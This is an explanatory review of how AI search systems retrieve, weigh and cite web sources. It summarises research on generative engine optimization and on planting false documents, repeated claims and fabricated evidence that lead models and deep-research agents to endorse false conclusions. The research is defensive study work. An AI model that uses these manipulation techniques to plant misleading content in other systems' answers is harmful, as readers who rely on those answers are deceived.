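# How language models judge source credibility and how that judgment is gamed

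## How AI search turns web pages into an answer, and what credibility means

AI search products such as ChatGPT's web search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use a large language model to retrieve web pages and write a single answer, usually with citations. The underlying technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model retrieved documents to read before it answers.

Older search engines returned a ranked list of links and left the reader to choose among them. In AI search, the search engine and the language model do most of the selection before the reader sees anything, and the model has to produce one answer from pages that may contradict each other. Readers depend on that selection being good, while anyone promoting a product or cause wants their own page selected, because its claims can then appear in a great many answers.

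### From the question to the citation

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) illustrates the problem with the question "is aspartame linked to cancer". Real web pages disagree about this artificial sweetener. One of the paper's examples, from Medical News Today, reports an observational study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer among heavy consumers of artificial sweeteners. Another, from Reuters, covers a World Health Organization agency's plan to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic". It gives much of its space to critics of the plan, including two industry associations, and notes that regulators around the world authorise the sweetener.

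An AI search product may not search the web at all when someone asks it a question, since the model can answer from what it learned in training. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Some of this variation comes from the standing instructions that a company writes for its model. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-chat's instructions to an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's count, so most of the difference between the two lies in the models themselves. According to Google's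 *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google shows overviews only where its systems have high confidence in the answer, and it sets a higher bar for supporting sources on subjects such as health.

If the model does search, it first rewrites the question. Nearly 80% of the user prompts that Amani and colleagues collected ran to more than 20 terms, while almost all the resulting search queries had fewer than 15. Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". In a guide for website owners announced in May, Google (2026) gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The aspartame question could become one query about the cancer agency's ruling and another about regulators' safety limits. The wording of a query determines which pages compete.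 Wan and colleagues searched for "aspartame is safe" and "aspartame is harmful" to collect both sides, although the two searches returned many of the same pages. Google acknowledges that asking why an iguana is a good pet and asking why it isn't may bring different responses.

In the next step, retrieval, a search engine matches each query against its index, the store of pages its crawler has already visited, and returns candidates. According to Google's guide, a page can appear in Google's AI features only if it is in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. OpenAI ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant and reliable information, but does not list them. Some judgment of reliability therefore happens before the language model receives any text. That judgment is limited by the candidates available, and in a data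 void, a topic with little or no reliable content, there may be no good ones.

A system may then rerank the candidates using a second, finer score and keep the top few. Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that publishers generally don't see the full candidate set or the reranking scores.

The model seldom receives a whole page as a person would see it. Wan and colleagues cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), used a small model to score each window's similarity to the question, and passed on only the best window, without the page's address or date. Deployed products often pass on less. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model of its family, on facts that had changed after its training. Using its own search tool, Luna answered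 from the snippets alone, without opening a page, in 53.6% of search episodes. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal five months after his successor had started, relying on 18 search results that it never opened.

How often a model skips the pages depends on its search tools as well as the model. Luna skipped them only 9.9% of the time when it had a fixed menu of ten results and a different set of search tools. Across the seven model configurations that worked from this menu, 6.4% of snippet-only answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. A model that stopped at the snippet would also miss a note halfway down an aspartame page saying that a drinks company paid for the research.

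Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, which are an imperfect record of what it used. Amani and colleagues found claims in answers that matched search results the answers did not cite. Answers can also cite pages that contradict them. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to out-of-date answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to correct answers.

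A deep-research agent, which runs many searches on its own and writes a long report with sources, repeats this loop until it has enough to write. It words new queries partly from earlier results, so an early page can influence later searches by supplying their vocabulary, and no citation will show that influence. More searches don't guarantee more reading. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), five systems cited mostly from search results rather than from pages they had opened. Another agent, QUEST, visited pages often but received only extracts filtered for what it was looking for.

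### The arithmetic of citation

Martinez reduces the process to an identity. For any given page,

Pr(cited) = Pr(search is used) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved).

As an invented example, suppose a product searches the web for 80% of questions about aspartame, retrieves a particular page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page in half of the answers for which it retrieved it. The page is then cited in 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4%, of answers. If its publisher rewrote it so persuasively that the model cited it every time it was retrieved, the figure would rise only to 8%. Tripling the original chance of retrieval, without changing how often the model cites the page once retrieved, would raise the figure to 12%. A rewrite could even lower the figure to 2.8% if it raised the citation rate after retrieval from 50% to 70% but halved the number of retrievals.

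The same page's citation rate could correctly be reported as 50%, 5% or 4%, depending on whether the count covers answers for which the system retrieved the page, answers that used search, or all answers. Martinez warns against mixing these denominators. Whether the system searches at all matters in practice, because in one of the studies he reviews, 57.8% of repeated ChatGPT runs involved no web search.

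Citation also doesn't imply belief, since an answer may cite the Medical News Today page in order to discount it. Martinez therefore distinguishes citation from "absorption", what a source contributes to the facts and wording of an answer, and from "fidelity", whether the source supports the claim that the answer attributes to it. Much of the research on credibility is about absorption, even where researchers can count only citations.

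### Two kinds of credibility

Source credibility is how far a claim deserves belief because of who makes it. Message credibility is how far it deserves belief because of its content, evidence and presentation. The Reuters article shows how the two can differ. It also shows how one source can contain others, since the publisher is a well-regarded news agency but some of the people it quotes represent companies that sell sweeteners and sweetened drinks.

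In the classic experiment on sources, Hovland and Weiss (1951, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*) gave Yale students short articles on current controversies and varied only the source named at the end. Some students read an article saying that an atomic submarine was feasible, or one saying that it was not, under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others read the same articles under the name of *Pravda*, which 1% trusted. Averaged over four topics, opinions shifted toward the article in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. The sample was small (61 students, four articles each), and the effect varied by topic. The gap was 36 percentage points on submarines, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist shifted opinions slightly more than *Fortune* did.

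The students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources. Four weeks later, the gap in opinion had almost disappeared because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss attributed this to students remembering the content but no longer associating it with its source. A retrieval system that extracts a passage from a page and discards the URL also separates content from source, but does so immediately.

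Fogg and Tseng (1999), two researchers on human-computer interaction, further divided credibility into four types, which are described in a companion article, *Credibility and Computing Technology*. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through awards, titles or endorsements. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives web examples of these three types, respectively an address ending in .org, a prize from *PC Magazine* and a professional-looking design. The fourth type, experienced credibility, is built up through a person's first-hand dealings over time. A model that starts most conversations afresh has little opportunity for that.

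The categories carry over to language models with some adjustment. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) treat a model's preference for a government agency over a social media user as presumed credibility, and its preference for a newspaper with a larger circulation as reputed credibility. They pair equally plausible facts about invented people and places to hold the message constant. Wan and colleagues do roughly the reverse, removing the source's address and comparing what the passages contain. They also reduce each page to its text, which removes the visual part of surface credibility and leaves only things like tone and references, the parts a publisher can change most easily.

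*Credibility and Computing Technology* also distinguishes the gullibility error, which is accepting information that isn't credible, from the incredulity error, which is rejecting information that is. An easy way to make fewer errors of one kind is to make more of the other. For example, a model that discounted every unfamiliar site would be hard to fool, but it would also ignore the small laboratory that ran the only relevant experiment.

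### Optimization and manipulation

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that AI search retrieves, cites or repeats it. The term dates from a November 2023 paper, and an industry has since grown up around the practice. In its guide for site owners, Google says that they don't need special files or AI-specific rewriting, and that seeking "inauthentic 'mentions'" across the web helps less than it might seem. It also says that producing pages for every variation of a query to manipulate AI responses violates its spam policy. Google has an interest in protecting its ranking system, and it provides no measurements to support this advice.

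Much GEO is harmless or useful, since a clearer page with better evidence helps human readers as well as the model. Martinez argues that optimization and manipulation both aim to gain visibility, so that aim cannot distinguish them. He proposes four tests, all of which a change to a page should pass. Under these tests, a sweetener manufacturer that rewrites its page on aspartame safety must first keep the facts and their qualifications true, so it may not change "no clear evidence of harm at normal intakes" to "proven safe". Second, any statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. Third, the page must inform its readers and contain no hidden instructions to the model. Fourth, the manufacturer must disclose its commercial interest and not disparage competitors with made-up claims.

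These tests work better for an investigator than for the model. In a 512-token passage, an invented statistic in fluent prose looks the same as a real one, and telling them apart requires a check outside the page. The tests are also applied to one page at a time, so a hundred accurate pages, each with its disclosure, would seem to pass all four even if together they made a single company's view look like a consensus.

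### What each kind of study can observe

Laboratory experiments that place chosen text before a model assume retrieval and measure only the last factor in Martinez's identity, the model's agreement with the text. So do tests in which researchers give a commercial product the addresses or files to read. Asking a model to rate a website involves none of the three factors. Audits of deployed products record the citations displayed, but *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) both caution against treating these as a full record of retrieval. Logs can show more. Amani and colleagues used donated conversations to see the queries and results behind each answer. However, Anthropic encrypts the text of search results it returns to developers, so outsiders using its interface can count only the pages that the model fetched in full. A field experiment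 that plants a page on the live web measures the product of all three factors, but usually does not show which stage let the page through or stopped it. Researchers who build their own search pipeline can measure each stage separately, but only in a system without real users. Reports of real campaigns may document what a publisher did and what the answers later contained, but they rarely include a comparison without the campaign. Theoretical work observes none of the stages and has to assume how the model responds.

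## Experiments that change what a page says

Researchers can test directly which parts of a page influence a model by changing one part and seeing whether the answer changes. Wan and colleagues did this with ConflictingQA, the dataset that contains the aspartame question. GPT-4 wrote its yes-or-no questions, on topics ranging from nuclear energy to sleep. For each question, the researchers collected real web passages on both sides. Two models labelled the stance of every passage, and the researchers kept only the passages on which the models agreed. The version for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

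In each trial a model received two passages, one supporting yes and one supporting no, and had to pick an answer using only what they contained. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model sided with it:

WR(p, q) is the number of trials in which the answer to question q agrees with passage p, divided by the number of all trials that pair p with an opposing passage.

Every passage faced at least five opponents, and each pair appeared in both orders because models can favour a passage based on its position. A passage with six opponents therefore had twelve trials, and nine wins would give it a win rate of 75%.

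The researchers first looked at which features of the unedited passages correlated with winning. Readability and vocabulary size did not. Similarity in meaning between passage and question, as scored by a small retrieval model, strongly predicted winning for Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM and Claude Instant. It did not for GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, although that analysis had only 38 samples.

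They then made ten kinds of edit to the passages that supported yes. Six changed the style or added signs of credibility, either by adding scientific references, a fake author's contact details or extra information, or by making the tone more confident, technical or objective. The other four made the passage more relevant to the question, for example by adding keywords or an opening sentence that named the question the text was about. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the style edits had a neutral or negative effect on win rates, while the relevance edits raised them substantially. The paper shows the effect sizes in a chart, without a table of figures.

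Some of the edits changed more than their labels indicate. The instruction to add references supplied none, so Claude Instant had to come up with its own, and a model that ignored those references may have been right to do so. One "objective" rewrite changed a passage calling landlines "probably more secure than a cell phone" to say that they "may offer more secure communication", which is more neutral but also answers the question less firmly. One relevance edit inserted a sentence stating the desired answer, which adds a claim as well as relevance. The edit that inserted a sentence naming the question adds no claim, so it is better evidence that relevance itself has an effect.

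### Relevance as a cue to belief

An invented example shows how little has to change. The question is whether houseplants clean indoor air, and the first passage reads:

> Researchers sealed a potted ivy in a glass chamber with a measured dose of benzene. A day later, half the benzene was gone.

The second passage is the same except for its opening:

> The following text is about whether houseplants clean indoor air. Researchers sealed a potted ivy in a glass chamber with a measured dose of benzene. A day later, half of the benzene was gone.

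Both versions compete against a passage saying that opening a window changes the air in a room much faster than a few plants can clean it. If the first version won 10 of 20 trials and the second won 14, the win rate would rise from 50% to 70% with no new evidence. Neither version addresses the problem that a living room is not a sealed chamber. The added sentence only saves the model from having to infer that an experiment on one ivy is relevant to a question about homes.

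It makes some sense to give weight to that sentence when publishers are honest, because an author who has the question in mind is more likely to have answered it than one who mentions ivy in passing. Suppose that 60% of the pages that answer a question state it near the top, and that 20% of the pages that merely touch on the subject do so. Finding the question near the top then triples the odds that a page answers it. But the sentence is easy to add, and if every publisher added it, it would no longer distinguish the two kinds of page.

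Even among honest pages, relevance helps more with choosing what to read than with deciding what to believe. The Reuters and Medical News Today articles both address aspartame and cancer, so relevance doesn't show which is right. A reference could help, since a reader can look it up. The models in ConflictingQA couldn't look anything up, so the fact that references had little effect on them is a less serious failing than it first appears.

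### Later tests of style and substance

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, objected that the wording of the ConflictingQA questions can push a model toward one answer. They worded 107 public controversies neutrally and gave nine models human-written arguments from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon site. The arguments still had large effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which split evenly on whether to take down historic statues, favoured removal every time when it read only arguments for it and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when it read only arguments against. A single dissenting argument could also reverse a model's answer. Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act in every trial when it read only arguments against the law, but in only 6.7% of trials when one argument in favour was added. Relevance can't explain why one argument prevailed over several others, since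 all of them addressed the issue.

In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, retrieved web passages about them, and measured how far each passage moved two small open models toward its verdict. As in ConflictingQA, references to outside sources had little to do with a passage's influence. Similarity between passage and claim also had little to do with it, which seems to contradict Wan and colleagues, but the two studies measured similarity differently. Hagström and colleagues counted shared words, and overlap in wording had been the weaker predictor in ConflictingQA as well. They also showed the model one passage at a time, so it never had to choose between a more relevant passage and a less relevant one. Refuting passages from fact-checking sites had more influence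 than other refuting passages, possibly, the researchers suggest, because such sites discuss the claim directly and in assertive language. If so, counting shared words would miss the effect of that directness.

Newer models also seem to respond little to tone. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), researchers rewrote 50 genuine celebrity-gossip articles in the style of hard news. GPT-5.2 had wrongly called 11 of the originals fake. After the rewrite, it judged 2 of those correctly but called 7 others fake, so its error rate rose from 22% to 32%. Fifty articles are too few to establish that a serious tone hurts, but the results give no sign that it helps.

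Substance can matter much more. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept false claims fixed and varied the fabricated evidence for them. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest claims was 1.94 without evidence. Evidence from an earlier, cruder method lowered it to 1.72, while evidence revised three times to remove conflicts with well-known facts raised it to 3.91. GPT-5 evidently responded to the content, since it discounted the poor fabrications. However, it had no opposing pages to compare with the better ones, and most AI searches would return some.

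Models may also notice a weakness in the evidence but give it little weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether a photograph, log or other record showed all or only part of the disputed item's identifier. Among the 12 models with usable results, this changed the share of answers favouring one side by between 0.8 and 15.1 percentage points. The change was 4.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but its answers reversed completely when the researchers swapped the two sources' track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but its answers didn't change at all when the records were swapped.

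A similar pattern appears when models learn from documents in training instead of reading them when answering. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that asserted a false fact. It made no difference whether the documents mentioned real people and institutions, fictional ones or none, but restating the fact more directly strengthened the model's belief in it.

### One false conclusion in several formats

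Deep-research agents search repeatedly, so they have more chances to check a claim. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues devised one false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. A model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, in four formats and under the names of publishers in three tiers of apparent authority. One task concerns simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. Its false conclusion is that a chemistry program has a new setting that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it.

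The researchers put these documents among the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They also gave them to Google's Gemini Deep Research as files, with its web search left on. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely quoted or refuted it. Without planted documents, none of the open-source agents' reports reached the false conclusion. On average, 54.7% did with one document and 61.0% with three. Adding more than three did not raise the rate. The rates below are for the standard setting of up to three documents.

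| Format and publisher tier | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper, high tier | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog, high tier | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high tier | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high tier | 37.5% | 28% |
| Research paper, middle tier | 57.7% | 46% |
| Research paper, low tier | 46.2% | 8% |

A scientific appearance helped here, whereas adding references had not helped in ConflictingQA. This is partly because the formats differ in content. In the catalyst example, the paper version reports error figures from 100 systems and a survey of 327 research groups, which the social media version leaves out. The tasks also differ, because passages in ConflictingQA always competed with a passage supporting the opposite answer, while few web pages will say that a software setting someone has just made up doesn't exist. The comparison between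 publisher tiers is cleaner because the writing instructions called for equal quality in every tier and varied only the apparent publisher.

The failures occurred even though the models could spot the false documents. Before the experiment, five models with search tools checked every document, and only those that all five judged misleading stayed in the collection. The five included the three models that ran the open-source agents, yet these agents often built on the documents in the middle of a research task. When the documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. Further research evidently gave the agents some opportunity to replace a bad source.

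### Tool results and plain text

Search results usually reach a model as a tool result, a marked message containing an outside program's output. If models trusted these messages more than ordinary text, every retrieved page would gain some credibility just by arriving through a search. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this on Claude Opus 5 in three small studies in August. The model had to name the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and in the key trials the only code provided was wrong.

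In the first study, Opus 5 gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when that code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier message from the assistant. In a preregistered repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. Bronder could not identify why the rate for tool results had halved.

The third study used a stronger comparison. It told the model in advance to inspect two records, then delivered both in the final message, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. Opus 5 gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the ordinary text did. This did not support the preregistered prediction that tool results would have more influence, but with both rates so close to 100%, the study could not show that the two channels have equal influence either. It did show that ordinary text could also mislead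 the model when the task presented it as a record to consult. In the first two studies, the task had told the model to retrieve only the tool result. Fit with the task may therefore explain much of the original gap, which would make it similar to the relevance effect in ConflictingQA.

Following the record was arguably sensible, since nothing in the conversation contradicted it. Marking the record as unchecked and adding other details did not help. Opus 5 still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and it accepted a correct code in only 3 of 12, down from 11 of 12. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, Opus 5 used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time.

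### From a fixed context to a live search

The edits in ConflictingQA came after retrieval, so the win rates don't measure how an edit affects retrieval. On a live website, an added sentence would also affect whether the page ranks and which window of text the system extracts. Matching the question more closely might help at both steps, although a search engine could treat a page full of keywords as spam.

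Planting a page among search results comes closer to real use, but researchers still decide that the page will appear. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results in a closed web of 15,476 invented articles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while that of a small group of people fell from 98% to 93%. The researchers suspect that models rely on the top result, but they did not vary the false article's position. Zhu and colleagues moved planted documents from the front of the results to the back, and the rate of false conclusions fell only from 66.2% to 64.5%. Another possible explanation is that the false article made its case in one place, whereas no single truthful article contained the complete answer.

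Results also vary greatly between models. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted pages promoting particular products or services among real search results. Across all their designs, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted item in 31.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Sonnet's caution also led to the incredulity error. In a side test without planted pages, it rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent program, in 8 of 10 cases.

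Zhu and colleagues went some way toward separating retrieval from belief. For paper-style documents from high-tier publishers, they split the rate of false conclusions into two factors:

Pr(false conclusion) = Pr(planted document retrieved) × Pr(false conclusion, given retrieved).

With Intern-S1-Pro, the WebThinker agent retrieved a planted document in 72.0% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55.0% overall. The figures for DeerFlow were 94.0% and 80.9%, or 76.0% overall. Most of the 21-point difference came from retrieval, since the two agents adopted the conclusions of retrieved documents at similar rates. The gap between papers and social media posts may likewise come partly from searches returning papers more often. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini showed the same preference when it received the documents as files. The documents in the open-source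 tests were also written to be easy to retrieve, and they were in the retrieval pool from the start, unlike a new page on the live web.

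## Experiments that change the named source or repeat a claim

The experiments described so far mostly changed the content of a page. To measure the effect of a source's name, researchers have to keep the content fixed and change only the source. Schuster and colleagues did this with pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. In one example, both tables describe Sarah Kim, a small business owner, and differ only in her date of birth. The table from the civil registry of an invented town gives 14 August 1987, the one from a social media user gives 15 October 1986, and the model has to choose one of the dates.

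No model could have learned Sarah Kim's birthday in training, and the two dates are equally believable. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs from 373 invented entities, changing one attribute at a time. They changed quantities such as budgets by no more than 20%, and one researcher checked every altered value by hand. When they left the sources out, the 13 models chose the altered value over the original between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, close to chance.

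The researchers also made up the sources. They combined invented town names with common American newspaper titles, such as "Herald", and with the names of public agencies. Individuals had ordinary names like Matthew Chen, and social media users had handles like @GrantedMortal7505. A real newspaper's name would have brought its politics and reputation into the experiment, whereas a model can infer little more from an invented name than that the source is a newspaper. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which anyone can download, and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

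### Measuring a source preference

For each pair, the researchers compared the probability of an answer with and without the sources:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named).

They took the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answer letters and rescaled them to add up to one. If a model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source and 0.70 when both do, its source preference is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 in favour of the registry. If the probability instead fell to 0.35, the source preference would be −0.15, in favour of the social media user. A model's final figure is its average source preference over all pairs.

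The subtraction removes other influences on the model's answer, including the order of the tables, which strongly affected many of the models. For example, a model might give the first table a probability of 0.80 whatever it contains. If naming the sources raises the probability of the registry's date from 0.80 to 0.90 when its table comes first, and from 0.20 to 0.40 when it comes second, the average preference is 0.15. The final answers alone would show the model choosing the registry's date only when its table came first. The measure can still understate source preferences, because a probability that starts at 0.80 has little room to rise. Models with more position bias tended to have weaker source preferences, so the researchers regard their estimates as conservative.

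A preference of 0.20 for the registry could reflect confidence in the registry or doubt about the social media user. To help separate the two, the researchers also paired a table from each type of source with one labelled "No source available". All 13 models preferred the table with a source, even when that source was an unknown person. But when the researchers removed the label and no longer mentioned sources in the instructions, naming an individual had mixed effects. Almost all the models still favoured institutions, though less strongly.

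### The order of preference

The combined ranking across models put government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or labeled the answers with numbers instead of letters.

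Government sources may have had an advantage partly because the agencies suited the questions. The researchers devised agencies for each type of entity, so facts about people came from a civil registry, the obvious place to look up a date of birth. A model that trusts a registry for birth dates might not trust a ministry's account of its own spending.

Among sources of the same type, all the models tended to prefer the more popular ones. They favoured newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To test whether the models simply favoured the table with the larger number beside it, the researchers relabelled the newspapers' circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

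Personal details had weaker effects. Most models slightly preferred a person with an academic title, such as "Prof. Evan Mason", to one without. They also slightly preferred older people, women, and newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question. By contrast, some of the research the paper cites on human audiences found that men came across as more credible than women.

These experiments forced the model to choose between two facts, although declining to answer would often have been more sensible. In a further test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, even when no source was named and nothing else distinguished the two facts. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59.4% without sources and 45.8% with them. For most of the other models, naming the sources changed this probability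 little. Eleven models kept the same order of preference as before, so the order does not depend on the model being forced to choose.

The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any facts to judge. They compared the answers with the models' earlier choices in 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper or older against younger people, making 195 comparisons across the 13 models. In 139 of these, the stated preference ran in the same direction as the actual one and was significantly stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only models to favour younger people over older ones when choosing between facts, but they favoured older people when asked. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their choices. A model's stated preferences therefore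 usually show the direction of its actual ones, but they exaggerate their strength and miss some of the exceptions.

### Real publishers, journals and shops

AI search returns pages from particular publishers, and a publisher's name conveys more than the type of source it is. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested 12 mostly small models on real news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They asked the models directly which of two sources was better. They also gave the models two articles with the same meaning, labelled with different outlets, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. A source's score was the share of its comparisons that it won.

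The larger models had stronger preferences and largely agreed on which sources ranked highest. The models' choices were more divided over news outlets than over journals or shops. As in the experiments with invented sources, the models' answers to direct questions were more extreme than their choices between articles, and how closely the two matched varied widely.

Preferring a well-regarded outlet can be reasonable in this test, because the articles were equivalent and the model had to choose one. The models also took the subject into account. They chose a paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

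The models were less reliable at recognising the same source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck. The real organisation loses some credibility as a result. The finding also suggests that impostors could benefit, since the models seemed to respond to how closely a label resembled a familiar name. Some models also responded differently to a newspaper's age depending on whether the label gave the number of years or the founding date. Some favoured outlets with fewer followers, whereas every model that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured invented users with more followers.

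Khan and colleagues then used real articles that differed in content. The website AllSides collects coverage of the same event from outlets on the American left, centre and right. For each of 3,855 events, a model received three articles, one from each group, and chose one. The researchers ran the test with the outlet names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles. Showing the names strengthened most of the larger models' preference for articles from the left and centre, and swapping them changed which articles these models picked. A right-leaning article was more likely to be chosen when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

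The swaps matter for measuring political bias because a model that picks few articles from right-leaning outlets might disagree with them, or it might be responding to the outlets' reputations for quality. Those reputations could be accurate, outdated or themselves politically slanted. The experiment separates the effect of the name from that of the text, but it doesn't measure each outlet's accuracy, so it cannot show how much weight the name deserved.

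Instructing the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Instructions worked better in another of the team's experiments, in which models chose between sellers on Amazon. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. One likely reason is that the price instruction gave a specific criterion, whereas an instruction to be unbiased doesn't specify which habits count as biases or what to do instead.

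Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had more success with a prompt that addressed models' preconceptions about sites. They studied 12 models acting as search agents and compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position. Each model favoured some sites and avoided others. Hiding the site weakened the preference, while relabelling an item with a favoured site made the model more likely to select it. The researchers traced part of the effect to missing information, which models filled in with their preconceptions. Supplying the missing details reduced the preference, as did the prompt.

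The effect of a name is harder to isolate in ordinary citations. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers gave models a list of ten news outlets to draw on. ChatGPT and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most often, and rarely cited Fox News, the *New York Post* or the *Washington Examiner*. The pattern was less clear in Gemini, but 99.4% of its citations fell outside the list, leaving little to compare. Unlike the label swaps, these counts cannot separate a preference for an outlet from differences in what the outlets had published on the claims. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem in *Media Source Matters More than Content*. According to Schuster and colleagues' summary, it found that political bias in source selection strongly influences which news articles models cite.

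### Two sources, or one source twice

A credible source can lose to a less credible one that appears more often. Schuster and colleagues tested this by setting one government source against social media users, the source types that had ranked highest and lowest. Adding a second user who agrees with the first puts another person behind the claim and repeats the claim in the model's input. To separate these two changes, the researchers arranged the tables in three ways and measured how far each arrangement shifted the source preference from its value with one table on each side.

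| Tables supporting the less credible side | Different users | Copies of the table | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the table repeated | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

All 13 models favoured the social media side when its table was printed twice, whether the copies came from one user or two. When a single copy was attributed to both users, the models kept to the government's answer. Giving the second copy a new username raised the average shift only from 30.0 to 33.9 points. Most of the apparent deference to a majority was therefore repetition bias, a tendency to believe a claim more because it appears more often.

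People show a similar pattern, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate to someone who has seen it before. The cause may be different in a language model. Each copy adds more text containing the same answer, and that alone could raise the answer's probability. Repetition also worked when the repeated table had no source, overturning the models' earlier preference for facts with a source. The effect was even stronger when neither side had a source, so naming a source somewhat weakened it.

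Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader then finds a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. Two more reports of the same quality, each based on separate work, would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if those two reports were copies that would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, the probability should stay at 50%. A reader who mistook the copies for independent reports would still arrive at 94%, and a publisher could cause that error with one original report and two copies.

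Two anonymous accounts that agree may not be independent, since they might belong to the same person or one might have read the other. The modest shift when two users are named above one table could therefore be reasonable, and the experiment doesn't establish how large the correct shift would be. The repeated table is a clearer failure because both copies appear under the same username.

### Why a warning was not enough

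To counter the effect of repetition, the researchers added an instruction to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, ending with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the Qwen models' preferences back toward the more credible source. It helped more when one user's table appeared twice than when two users each had one, which is appropriate because the second case includes a real second source. But in most cases, the warning did not restore the original order of preference.

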